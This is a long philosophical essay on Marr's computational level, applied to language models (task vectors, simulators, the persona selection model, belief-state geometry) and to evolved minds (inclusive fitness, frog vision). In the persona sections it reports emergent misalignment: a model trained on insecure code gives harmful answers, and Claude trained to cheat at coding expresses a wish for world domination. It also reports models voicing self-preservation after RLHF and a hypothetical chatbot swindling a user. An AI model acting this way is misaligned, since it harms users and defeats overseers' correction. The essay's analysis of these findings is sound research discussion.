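A task doesn't always correspond to one state, either. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared tasks given by example with the same tasks given by instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city". Of the 20 most important attention heads for each method, the two methods shared seven in the models with 3 billion weights and four in those with 8 billion. This counts against identifying the task with any single vector. It is not a serious problem for the task as a computational-level description, since Marr expected such descriptions to hold across different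 mechanisms.

The states can also be brief. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that after one complete example they could tell which task a prompt contained from the activity at almost any token. But a vector that made the model perform the task usually formed only at the token just before the answer. When a prompt combined several tasks, that vector covered only the first. On two counting tasks, the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that the models had with 32 examples.

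A single task vector may be unable to represent some tasks. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose that a task vector acts like one example, blended from those in the prompt. In the simplified networks they analyse, one example supports only a mapping that sends every input onto a single line. Suppose such a mapping had to turn *x* into *y* and *y* back into *x*. Both would lie on that line, so *y* = *cx* for some number *c*. Applying the mapping twice multiplies *x* by *c*² and must return *x*, so *c* is 1 or −1. The mapping can therefore swap *x* and *y* only if they are identical or exact opposites.

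Dong and colleagues checked this by asking a language model to switch the case of letters, so that *a* becomes *A* and *B* becomes *b*. With ten examples in the prompt, the model was always right. With a task vector, it was right 55 per cent of the time, because it usually gave the right letter but often in the wrong case. Copying and antonyms were exceptions, as the theory predicts. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a vector as formed only if it does about as well as the full prompt and better than no prompt. By that standard, case-switching has no task vector in this model, although the model performs the task perfectly. Failing to find a compact state is therefore weak evidence that a network isn't doing a task.

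Finding a vector that helps is not conclusive either. In *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026) studied text classification. They split each vector into a part that favours all the permitted labels, a part that favours the right label over the others, and a remainder. Changing the strength of the first two parts often improved accuracy, but adjusting the vector along random directions sometimes did too. Better performance alone therefore does not establish that a direction means what researchers say it means. Stronger evidence is that each part, added by itself, changed the outputs in the expected way.

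Most of this evidence comes from small models and one-word answers. It is good evidence that some tasks are states of a network, but nobody has shown the same for a task like drafting a contract.

### One model, too many tasks

A cash register has one operation to explain, whereas a language model has a new task with every request. Users can also make the same request for different purposes. A tourist, a teacher preparing an answer key and a lawyer checking another translator's work might all paste in the same letter and ask for a translation in the same words. If the user's full purpose determined the computation, the model would be computing three different things, even though its input, activity and output probabilities would be the same each time. The view that the computational level is the user's task is therefore plausible only for tasks that the prompt specifies.

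This still leaves indefinitely many tasks, and *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports that models can even learn several from one prompt simultaneously. A defender could say that the model has one general task, which is to do whatever the prompt asks, much as a phone runs a calculator one minute and a map the next. That description suits an assistant reasonably well, but not a base model, which may answer a question with another question. It is also much less informative than next-token prediction, which McCoy and colleagues used to work out which ciphers would be difficult for a model.

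Another option is to accept a separate theory for each task. Marr had one theory for edge detection and another for stereo vision, even though both concerned the same visual system. But a visual system has to solve those problems throughout its life, whereas a prompted task may last for one reply. Separate theories would be most useful for tasks that many prompts share, such as translation.

### Tasks the model cannot do

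If a user asks for next week's winning lottery numbers, a model can produce six valid numbers, but it hasn't computed the winning ones. The user's purpose sets a standard for the output, which the learned function may or may not meet.

An internal task state doesn't close this gap. A network could have a state that made it produce lottery numbers, but the numbers would still be guesses. Nadaf found that function vectors worked better on tasks the model already did well without them (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87), and concluded that they redirect existing abilities rather than add new ones. Spelling a word backwards, for example, succeeded only 3 to 39 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

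The task therefore fits Marr's "why" better than his "what". It describes what the model computes only where the model does the task reliably, and how reliable the model must be depends on how one scores its performance.

### The model or the deployed system?

Many requests reach a model through other software, which may add instructions and documents to the prompt and treat some of the model's output as commands. For example, if the model writes a database query, a program runs it and puts the result into the next prompt. The model then continues, still by predicting tokens.

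In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate this whole arrangement, not just the model. One of his examples is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. That comparison involves different models, so the tools may not explain the whole gap. A test of current facts gives a cleaner comparison because it used GPT-4 both with and without retrieved documents in its prompt. GPT-4 was 32.6 to 49.0 per cent more accurate with the documents.

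The arrangement can include people. In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored two percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors using conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the model assessed each case separately before the model combined their assessments. These doctors' accuracy was 82 to 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for doctors using conventional resources.

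These cases suggest that the user's task often belongs to the deployed system. When someone asks about a gene, the system finds the answer, while the model only writes a suitable query and reads the result. Both steps map text to text, so they can be parts of the learned function. The lookup is not part of that function because the database does it.

One could object that an accountant who uses a calculator still does the accounts. People credit her with the whole job because she decides what to calculate and notices when a result looks wrong. A model that chooses its own tools and checks their results could be credited with the whole task for similar reasons. Those reasons are weaker when a developer's script fixes every step and calls the model only to fill in a form.

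Legal responsibility doesn't settle who or what performs a task. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's false information and rejected the idea that the chatbot could be separately responsible. A shop is likewise responsible for its cash register's mistakes, even though the register does the adding.

The distinction between model and system also affects how we interpret a refusal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has some censorship in its weights, but its official app also has filters that can interrupt or overwrite a reply on politically sensitive subjects. If a filter replaces an answer about Taiwan, the model has answered the question even though the user sees a refusal. Someone who tested only the app could wrongly attribute that refusal to the weights.

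## Is a language model a simulator?

On the simulator view, a language model computes a general rule for how text continues, while goals and tasks belong to the characters and processes that the rule generates. The view still explains the computation by low prediction loss, but it gives a fuller account of what a good predictor has to do. It also explains how the same weights can produce a patient teacher in one conversation and a rude customer in the next.

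### A rule and its characters

In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous author janus (2022) called a model trained to predict text a simulator, and the things it generates simulacra. janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a falling rock and a person sitting an exam. If the person fails, we attribute the failure to the person, not to the laws. Similarly, a base model continuing a story about a smuggler and a customs officer gives each character plausible next moves, although the two want opposite things, and it writes an arrest if the story is heading for one.

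janus summed this up as the prediction orthogonality thesis: a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of its own power. One argument for keeping the characters' goals apart from the model comes from how pretraining works. Because the network's outputs don't affect the text it has to predict, pretraining can't favour a network that steers texts towards easy endings. An agent that wanted to predict well would have a reason to steer. janus therefore rejected the idea that a base model is an actor who wants to play roles, since that adds a player for whom there is no evidence.

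The argument shows that pretraining gives no incentive for such goals, but it doesn't rule out a network acquiring them by accident. *Simulators* therefore limits its claim to networks that have really learned the objective. This is hard to establish from good predictions alone, as the network trained on planetary orbits showed.

A base model also differs from an oracle, a system built to give true answers. In *Janus' Simulators*, Alexander retells a story about a user who got a poor answer from a model, then asked how a very clever AI would answer the same question and got a good one. On his reading, the model was completing a text both times, but only the second text was about someone who would know the answer.

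### Twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) apply the idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. Their main example is twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A human player picks the object at the start, but a chatbot that agrees to think of one writes nothing down, and each of its answers only has to be consistent with the earlier ones.

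Suppose the chatbot has said that its object is man-made, smaller than a shoebox and usually found in a kitchen. A spoon, a mug and a corkscrew all fit. The player gives up, and the chatbot says it was thinking of a spoon. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may say it was a mug. The network computes the same probabilities both times because the text before the reply is the same. Only the random choice of a token differs, so the network had not selected the spoon before that choice.

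Shanahan and colleagues call the remaining objects a superposition, meaning a probability distribution, and think of a chatbot's character in the same way. The opening instructions and each later exchange rule out some characters and make others more probable, but the model never commits to a single one. They compare the model to an improvising performer rather than an actor with a script. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web version of the game for students and likens it to a "surprise version" described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the object emerges from the questions.

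The example depends on the model having nowhere to record its choice. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot could write the object in a hidden monologue, and models that reason before answering now routinely produce such text. If the note stays in the context, it fixes the object as firmly as a human player's choice would, though the model's rule for continuing the text is unchanged.

### Inferring what produces the text

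The simulator view says more than "it predicts the next token" because predicting well usually requires working out what kind of process is producing the text. "The patient was" continues one way in a hospital record and another in a comic novel. If *c* stands for a possible source of the text, then

*P*(next | text) = Σ *P*(*c* | text) × *P*(next | text, *c*)

where the sum runs over all the sources. The first factor is a belief about the source, and the second describes how that source would continue. However, a perfect predictor's probabilities satisfy this equation however it arrives at them, so the equation doesn't show that a network represents sources at all.

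Researchers can test this with data from a process they have designed. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which a source repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Suppose an observer who knows the pattern starts reading at an unknown point. After "01", the next digit must be the random one. After "10", the random digit is equally likely to have been the 1, in which case the next digit is 1, or the 0, in which case the next digit is 0.

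The next digit is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1 after "01" and after "10". But if it is 0, the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A predictor that remembered only its 50/50 forecast would lack information it needs one step later. The observer has to track a belief state, which gives a probability for each position in the pattern. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that it is less obvious whether a language model must do the same, because it can look back at all the earlier tokens.

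The researchers trained a small network on a source with three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this source, the points form a fractal. A linear readout of the 64 numbers in the network's final layer reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which text, the same method put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting method.

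Another source produced two random digits and then a third that depended on both. Many of its 36 belief states imply the same odds for the next digit, yet the network represented them differently. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between belief states (*R*² = 0.95) and matched differences in next-digit odds much less well (0.31). This need not conflict with what Vafa and colleagues found for Othello, because they tested how networks learned new problems, whereas Shai and colleagues looked for information already inside the network. Shai and colleagues did not test how the network updates its belief state.

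### From toy sources to language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six ordinary language models, with up to 9 billion weights, long strings of the letters F, Q and V. The strings came from 40 sources with hidden states, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data. After thousands of letters, the models predicted the sources well, and a linear readout recovered the belief states (peak *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99). When the researchers changed a model's activity to encode a different belief state, its predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief state. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect.

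These results suggest that a language model can identify an unfamiliar process from its context and track the process's current state. But Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models could predict well, and for most of these sources, the readout also scored surprisingly high on strings with only short-range patterns. Belief states include the odds for the next token, so the experiments don't show whether the other information in those states affects later predictions.

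Natural text is harder to test, because nobody knows its hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by having one model write ordinary-looking text while he nudged its internal activity in one of eight directions. The direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbour on a ring. He then trained a new network on the text alone. A linear readout of that network identified the current direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was made. For a network trained on text whose direction could jump to any of the other seven, the figure was 52 per cent. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the signs of each direction in the text, and only a little from the order of the directions.

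*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for belief states that large pretrained models use for natural language. Only one group of internal features passed both the prediction test and the intervention test. The paper leaves open whether models represent things like the type of discourse in this way.

There is therefore good evidence that networks can infer a hidden process, but little evidence about which processes they infer from everyday text. The evidence also supports calling a network a simulator only in the sense that it represents the process that produced the text. A weather forecaster has beliefs about a storm without containing anything that works like one, and a network could likewise encode accurate information about an author without reproducing the author's thinking.

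### The assistant as a character

If a base model can generate many characters, post-training might make it generate mostly one. Alexander describes post-training as punishing the model for simulating bad characters until it simulates only a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this into a general account of systems such as Claude, in which pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a user who talks to Claude is dealing with something like a character in a story that the network writes, and the network doesn't use the Assistant as a puppet for ends of its own.

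The account helps explain some odd behaviour. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version of the post, describes how Claude once told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. There is no obvious reason to train an assistant to say this, but a human character in an office might well say it.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) looked for personas inside post-trained models. It gave the models lists of first-person statements that a particular persona would make. As the lists grew longer, the models' internal states moved towards a vector for that persona. Some movement was to be expected, because each vector was the average internal state after 128 such statements. The result still shows that a persona can correspond to a region of a network's activity, and that a model can approach that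 region gradually as evidence accumulates.

The persona account also offers an explanation of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of harmful material makes it behave badly in general. In the best-known case, developers fine-tune a model to write insecure code, and it then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Persona selection model*, such code fits a malicious character better than it fits the Assistant, so training shifts the model towards the malicious character and its other traits.

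Bayes' rule shows how strong such a shift could be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a helpful programmer leaves a security hole without mentioning it in 2 per cent of programs, and a malicious one does so in 60 per cent. Each such program multiplies the odds that the author is malicious by 30, so three programs turn odds of 1 to 1,000 into 27 to 1. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, a helpful programmer would have supplied it too, and the odds would hardly move. *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026), a summary of the post, reports that the effect does disappear when the prompts explicitly request harmful code. We would not expect that difference if bad code simply damaged the network.

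*Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, a set of notes on the post, describes a similar case in which training Claude to cheat on coding tasks led it to express a desire for world domination. The proposed explanation is again that cheating suggests a malicious character.

But beginners also write insecure code, and most of them mean no harm. If training had made the model act like an incompetent programmer, the persona account could have explained that just as easily. Predicting malice would require an estimate of how closely the new examples match each character's behaviour in the pretraining text.

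### Predicting an author and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in 2023 that language models are predictors, not simulators, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Consider a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Someone can write the line "8633, 89, 97" by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them. A model that processes the line from left to right receives 8633 first, so it has to factor the number to predict the rest. If the primes had hundreds of digits, no known method could feasibly factor their product, but an ordinary computer could still write the line easily.

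The same is true of mistakes. An ideal predictor would have to know a person well enough to expect the particular mistake they make when they misremember a date, though the person needs no such knowledge to make it. Yudkowsky concluded that the training objective does not limit a model's intelligence to that of the people who wrote the text, and that we shouldn't expect a model to think as they do.

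*Simulators* accepts much of this. It says that a system able to predict everyone is more formidable than any person it predicts, and that many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, reflect facts about the world rather than anyone's aims. The simulator it describes extends a text one token at a time and need not contain a working copy of the author's mind. Yudkowsky's argument counts against a stronger reading, in which the network predicts authors by simulating their thoughts.

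Another reply is that a hard objective tells us little about a network that is far from meeting it. In a game of rock, paper, scissors where each player sees the opponent's move beforehand in an unbreakable code, perfect play would require breaking the code, but a player can win a third of the games without breaking it. Similarly, a language model that can't factor large numbers will spread its probability over many primes when it predicts a line listing a large number's prime factors, and its loss on that line will stay high.

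For actual models, the dispute is about where their abilities come from. We could ask a model to forecast an event directly, or ask it to continue a person's step-by-step reasoning about the event. If the second forecast is better, part of the model's ability comes from following the steps that people write down. The large gains from reasoning before answering suggest that this part is substantial, at least on some problems. But reinforcement learning has also shaped how these models reason, so some of the gains may come from that training instead.

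### A policy that imitates no one

Reinforcement learning is a harder problem for the simulator view. The rule seemed free of goals because the model did not train on its own text, and now it does. As janus notes, prediction loss scores each output directly, whereas rewards for whole sequences score outputs by what they lead to. With enough such training, a model might get the reward in ways that no author in the training text would have used, and its behaviour would then not simulate anyone.

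Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to base models and warned that the distinction between simulator and simulacra might break down after fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues leave open whether models will stay persona-like as developers use more reinforcement learning, and how anyone would notice if they did not. A reader commented on the post that this was especially important because developers may come to use more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

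A defender can reply that this training mostly reweights what the base model could already produce, as experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest. But a long series of small choices, each of which some person might have made, can add up to a plan that nobody would have followed.

### Whether "simulation" explains anything

Almost any output is something that some character would write. One can say that a polite chatbot is simulating a polite person and that a threatening chatbot is simulating a hostile one. Shanahan and colleagues cite experiments in which training on human feedback made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation, and they classify this as role-play too. If every result counts as role-play, then calling something role-play doesn't help us predict what the model will do next.

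The simulator view is stronger when it makes specific predictions. Shanahan and colleagues propose a way to distinguish three sources of false statements. A chatbot that is making things up should give very different answers when a user regenerates the reply. A chatbot playing an honest but misinformed character should keep giving the same answer. For example, a model trained before the 2022 football World Cup might keep naming France as champions. A chatbot playing a liar should adapt its story to what each listener knows. In their example, a dishonest car dealer lies about a car's age only to the buyer who doesn't know it, so a person who poses as two different buyers can catch the lie. These predictions could turn out to be false, and testing them doesn't require access to the weights.

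A chatbot's behaviour has equally real effects if it is role-play. Shanahan and colleagues observe that when a chatbot with email access tricks someone into sending money, the victim loses the money even if the chatbot was only playing a swindler. They concede that once a chatbot can act in the world, the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot.

As an account of Marr's top level, the simulator view uses the training objective to explain why the network computes what it does. It also offers a hypothesis about what the network computes, namely that it tracks which source is producing the text and what state that source is in. When the text is strings of letters from a designed source, researchers can write down those states and check whether the network tracks them. For a conversation with an assistant, nobody has a list of the possible characters or their probabilities,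 so the theorist usually names the character after seeing the behaviour.

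## Do evolved minds compute inclusive fitness or solve ecological tasks?

Biologists and psychologists disagree in a similar way about minds shaped by natural selection. Selection favoured brains that helped animals and their relatives reproduce, so some researchers describe brains as if they worked out which behaviour would best serve that end. Others say brains solve particular problems, such as catching prey, recognising kin and steering past trees. The second description fits what brains compute much better, but reproduction explains why those problems are worth solving and how an animal should trade one off against another.

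### Hamilton's rule

Animals sometimes help others at a cost to themselves. For example, a bird may put off breeding to bring food to its parents' new chicks. In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton explained how selection could favour this. An animal's relatives carry many of the same genes, so a gene for helping can spread through the offspring of those who receive the help. If helping costs the helper *c* offspring and gives the recipient *b* extra offspring, selection favours it when

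*rb* > *c*

Here *r* is relatedness, a measure of genetic similarity. It is 1 between an individual and itself, and 0 between that individual and a random member of the population. For full siblings it is 1/2, so selection favours giving up one offspring to help a full sibling if the sibling gains more than two. A half-sibling would have to gain more than four, and a cousin more than eight.

Hamilton also defined an organism's inclusive fitness. This is the number of offspring it has, minus those it has only because others helped, plus the extra offspring others have because of its behaviour, multiplied by its relatedness to those others. Harm counts with the opposite sign. Suppose a bird raises four chicks, one of which survived only because the bird's brother brought food, and the bird's own help lets its sister raise two more. Its inclusive fitness is 4 − 1 + 2 × 1/2, or 4. The chick that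 the brother saved counts towards his inclusive fitness instead. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, explain that without the subtraction, biologists would count the same offspring twice and wrongly predict what selection favours.

Hamilton's rule describes which behaviour spreads. It doesn't require the bird to know how closely it is related to anyone, or to multiply.

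### Why fitness is a poor guide to action

*From Evolution to Behavior* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1987) uses Marr's computational level to connect evolution with psychology. Marr's theories of vision depend on facts about the world, such as how surfaces reflect light, and the paper treats Hamilton's rule as the same kind of fact for theories of helping. Selection will not favour a program that makes animals help relatives when the helper's loss of fitness exceeds *rb*, the relative's gain in fitness multiplied by their relatedness.

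But the rule only defines what counts as adaptive behaviour. Cosmides and Tooby think a computational theory must also list what an animal has to work out to behave that way. It has to distinguish relatives from strangers and close relatives from distant ones, estimate the costs and benefits of helping, and combine all this into a decision. An animal can't inspect genes, so it has to rely on cues. Animals of one species might treat those they grew up with as kin, while animals of another might compare the smell or appearance of others with their own. The theory doesn't specify which cue a species uses, but researchers can use it to decide what to look for and to rule out any program that ignores kinship.

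Cosmides and Tooby argue that an animal could not choose its actions by the single rule of maximising its inclusive fitness. They test a simpler version, which is to choose the action that will lead to more grandchildren by the end of one's life. Suppose someone uses this rule to choose between eating fruit and eating faeces. A person who eats fruit and has six grandchildren still doesn't know how many the other diet would have brought. Watching other people takes two generations, and diet won't be the only difference between them. A person could go by smell, but dung flies find the same smell attractive, so the person would be relying on a more specific rule that selection has already supplied.

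The rule also doesn't help in finding options. Someone facing a charging tiger could run, sing or turn a cartwheel, and has no time to estimate how many grandchildren would follow from each. There is also no single sign of error that an animal could learn from, because the right behavior depends on the situation. For example, it is right to avoid close relatives as sexual partners, to help them when they are in need, and to keep away from them when they have a contagious disease.

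Cosmides and Tooby conclude that natural selection has produced a great many specialised programs, which goes further than their argument supports. An animal needs specific signs of success and failure, such as sweetness, pain and the smell of rot, but one general learning procedure could use all of them. Cosmides and Tooby would count an inborn taste as specialised knowledge, so such an animal would meet their requirement without a separate program for every problem. Dickins (2003), in *What can evolutionary psychology tell us about cognitive architecture?*, also questions the step from natural selection to a mind made of specialised parts. He criticises, among other assumptions, the idea that adaptive behaviour must be under fairly direct cognitive control.

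These objections don't justify the single rule, because even a rational analysis that began with fitness as the goal would have to derive smaller goals that an animal could detect and act on.

### Executing adaptations

In later work, Tooby and Cosmides described organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers. An adaptation is a trait that selection favoured because of some effect it had. For example, a newly hatched herring gull pecks at a red dot on its parent's beak, and the parent responds by regurgitating food. The chick's program makes it peck when it sees a red dot. Food and reproduction explain why gulls have this program, but the chick need not represent either.

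Executing adaptations and maximising fitness lead to different behaviour in situations that were rare or absent while the adaptations evolved. An animal that pursued fitness would adjust, whereas one that executes adaptations would keep doing what used to work. Cosmides and Tooby note that our species has spent over 99 per cent of its history hunting and gathering, so they expect some human behaviour to be maladaptive now. A taste for sugar would have helped people who lived on wild food, but it can make people ill where sugar is cheap.

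Contraception is an even clearer case. Many people seek sex while trying to avoid pregnancy, which is easy to understand if selection gave them a desire for sex, but puzzling if they are trying to have as many descendants as possible. Having fewer children may leave some families with more descendants in the long run, because the parents can provide more for each child, but this doesn't explain why some people use contraception to have no children at all.

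Adaptations can be flexible. Cosmides and Tooby expect programs whose output depends on an animal's size, its health or how many siblings will support it, so two animals with the same program may behave differently. Behaviour that suits the circumstances is therefore not evidence that an animal is pursuing fitness.

### Behaving as if maximising fitness

Many behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour helps animals survive and reproduce, nevertheless treat organisms as maximisers. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, say that selection leads organisms to act *as if* they were maximising inclusive fitness. This is not a claim about what goes on in an animal's head. Treating organisms this way lets biologists predict behaviour from costs, benefits and relatedness without knowing the genes or mechanism involved.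 For example, they can work out how many eggs a bird should lay, or how much food a cub should leave for its sibling, and check the prediction against what the animals do. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, likewise values knowing what adaptations are for because it helps researchers derive testable predictions. For Gardner and West (2014), in *Inclusive fitness*, Darwin's theory explains the purpose of adaptation as well as the process that produces it.

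The best argument for this approach is that a list of tasks doesn't specify how to balance them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each chick has an 80 per cent chance of surviving in a nest of five and a 50 per cent chance in a nest of seven. The smaller nest produces four survivors on average and the larger one 3.5. If the bird's task were to lay eggs, seven would be better, and if it were to keep each chick safe, a single egg might be best. Counting surviving offspring gives a single measure for balancing the two tasks, and weighting by relatedness extends that measure to the offspring of relatives.

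In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, Birch (2017) imagines a complex social strategy that selection improves in three stages. Early mutations increase what the animal gains for itself, later ones increase the help it gives relatives, and the last ones reduce what it loses by helping. The animal's own reproductive success falls in the middle stage, and its relatives may gain nothing in the other two. The animal's inclusive fitness rises in all three, so biologists can use it as the measure of improvement throughout.

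Much of this is compatible with Cosmides and Tooby's view, since they too use Hamilton's rule to identify the problems minds have to solve. They object to the further expectation that animals' behaviour will be optimal. Birch shares some of this doubt. How far selection improves a trait depends on the stability of the environment, the genes involved and chance, so he thinks researchers have to test in each case whether animals come close to maximising inclusive fitness.

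Researchers also dispute whether inclusive fitness is well defined. Hamilton's sum assumes that the effects of different animals' behaviour add up. If two hunters working together catch more than twice as much as one, it is unclear how to divide the extra food between them, as Levin and Grafen acknowledge. In Birch's example, an animal that gives an alarm call reveals its position to predators, so it benefits less from the calls of others. Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013), in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, conclude that the concept applies only in a limited set of cases. Birch replies that the assumption is approximately true when mutants differ only slightly from the rest of the population. If a mutation raises the probability of calling by 0.01 in both an animal and its neighbour, the non-additive effect is proportional to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, which is small enough to ignore.

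Fromhage and Jennions (2018), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, also regard the definition as contentious. Wild and West discuss an example from that paper, a species that breeds in pairs in which one partner has two young and the other has to help. If biologists subtracted all offspring that depend on help, the breeder would score 0 and the helper 2*r*, which absurdly implies that an animal should always prefer helping a relative to breeding. Wild and West answer that Hamilton's subtraction covers only help that differs from what is usual in the population. Every breeder in this species has a helper, so breeders' young still count towards their own inclusive fitness. An animal that breeds therefore gains two young and takes two from its partner, a net effect of 2 − 2*r*, which is positive unless the partners are genetically identical.

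These arguments are about how best to state the reason for a behaviour, and the gull chick's program is the same whichever side is right.

### What the frog is doing when it snaps

A frog snaps at small, dark objects that move. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* that some fibres in the frog's optic nerve respond to such objects. A frog will snap at a moving pellet but can starve among dead flies because they don't move.

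One can describe the frog as detecting a certain kind of moving object, catching flies (as in the account Williams takes from Shea), getting food or reproducing. Around a pond these usually happen together, but sometimes the frog does some without the others.

| What happens | Detecting a small, dark, moving thing | Catching a fly | Getting food | Reproducing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The frog snaps up a pellet | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | No help |
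| It eats a small, dark, edible beetle | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Helps |
| It swallows a fly too toxic to nourish it | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | No help |
| A sterile frog eats a nourishing fly | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | No help |

"Reproducing" is the least informative description of a frog's snap at a fly, because it also applies to the frog's stomach, legs and mating call. It explains why a frog should go without a fly when snapping would attract a heron, but not why the frog's eye responds to movement rather than, for example, warmth.

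Philosophers have used the frog to ask what a state in an animal's brain represents, and when it is mistaken. For Fred Dretske, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. The frog's signal indicates small, dark, moving things. But if nearly all such things in its habitat are insects, the signal also indicates insects, so this test alone isn't enough to determine which of the two it represents. In *Misrepresentation* (1986), Dretske argued that a simple system with one fixed cue can't clearly be wrong about anything beyond the cue, because we can always say that it reported the cue correctly. An animal that recognises prey by sight, sound and smell, and can learn new signs of it, can clearly be wrong about prey, because no fixed list of stimuli covers everything that could set off its signal, and what the stimuli have in common is the prey.

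Ruth Millikan looks instead at the parts of the animal that use the signal. The frog's tongue and stomach respond to the signal in a way that helped its ancestors only when food was there. The signal therefore means food, and snapping at a pellet is an error. This would be true however rarely the frog was right, even if nine snaps in ten caught nothing edible, as long as the tenth was enough to keep frogs alive.

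Karen Neander holds that the signal means what the visual system has the function of detecting, which is a small, dark, moving thing. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly, even though it gets no food. It would misrepresent if, for example, damage to its visual system made it snap at something large and still. Her view fits how we judge whether an eye is healthy, since we would find a fault in a frog's eyes if it could not respond to small moving things, but not if its owner merely surrounded it with pellets. It also fits experiments on toads, which hunt a strip of cardboard that moves lengthwise, like a worm, but usually ignore the same strip when it moves sideways. Saying that the toad detects food can't explain this difference, since the strip is not food in either case.

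Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection can't settle whether a frog detects flies or small dark things, because in the frog's habitat any mutation that made frogs better at catching one also made them better at catching the other. But if flies had stopped being nourishing, selection would no longer have favoured snapping at them, however small and dark they were. This supports Millikan's claim that food is the reason for the snap, but doesn't show that the eye detects food as such.

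Neander therefore better describes what the frog's visual system computes, and Millikan better explains why that computation is useful. Marr's theory of edges likewise combined a function with a fact about the world that makes it useful. For the frog, that fact is that small, dark, moving things near ponds are usually edible. Researchers can state both the function and the fact without deciding which of them gives the signal its content, unless they want to call the frog's snap at a pellet a mistake.

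### Did Marr give vision the wrong task?

The frog catches flies without a detailed description of their shape. The American psychologist James Gibson thought that vision in general evolved to guide action, and his followers have used this idea to criticise Marr. Warren (2012), in *Does this computational theory solve the right problem?*, credits Gibson with much of Marr's computational level, including the advice to establish the goal of vision and the facts about the world before studying the mechanism. Warren argues that Marr was wrong to assume that the goal is a general-purpose geometric description of the surroundings. If so, Marr's mistake is at the computational level, which he considered the most important.

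Marr's goal makes seeing look extremely difficult, because a flat image could come from any number of scenes. A small object nearby, for example, can produce the same image as a large one far away. The usual explanation is that the brain uses prior knowledge to choose the most likely scene. Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, objects that this only moves the problem, since an animal would need the knowledge before it could see. Gibson looked instead for patterns that, in the animal's normal surroundings, always accompany the thing it needs to perceive. The gannet times its dive using one such pattern, the expanding view of the water. People can steer in a similar way, because as they walk forward, everything in view streams outwards from the point they are heading for. To go through a doorway, they can keep that point inside the opening, without working out the dimensions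 of the room.

Warren's most detailed example is electric sensing in the African fish *Gnathonemus petersii*, which surrounds itself with a weak electric field and detects objects by the "shadows" they cast on its skin. A wider shadow may mean a larger object or a more distant one, and the shadow's peak strength depends on distance, size and material, so neither measurement alone is enough to determine distance. But the ratio of the shadow's steepest slope to its peak is inversely proportional to distance and, at a given distance, is the same for most sizes, shapes and materials.

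Metal spheres are an exception. A sphere at 3 cm produces the same ratio as a cube at 4.5 cm, and fish trained to swim to the nearer of two objects misjudged spheres by the predicted 1.5 cm. Such spheres are rare in the African rivers where the fish lives, so the ratio works well there.

A defender of Marr could say that this is an assumption about the world, much like Marr's assumption that most surfaces are smooth. Warren anticipates the objection that ecological constraints are just prior knowledge. One possible difference is that the fish may not store the assumption, because its habitat makes it true. But Marr's theory doesn't obviously require the brain to store a statement that surfaces are smooth either. At the computational level, what matters is that the fact holds and that the method depends on it.

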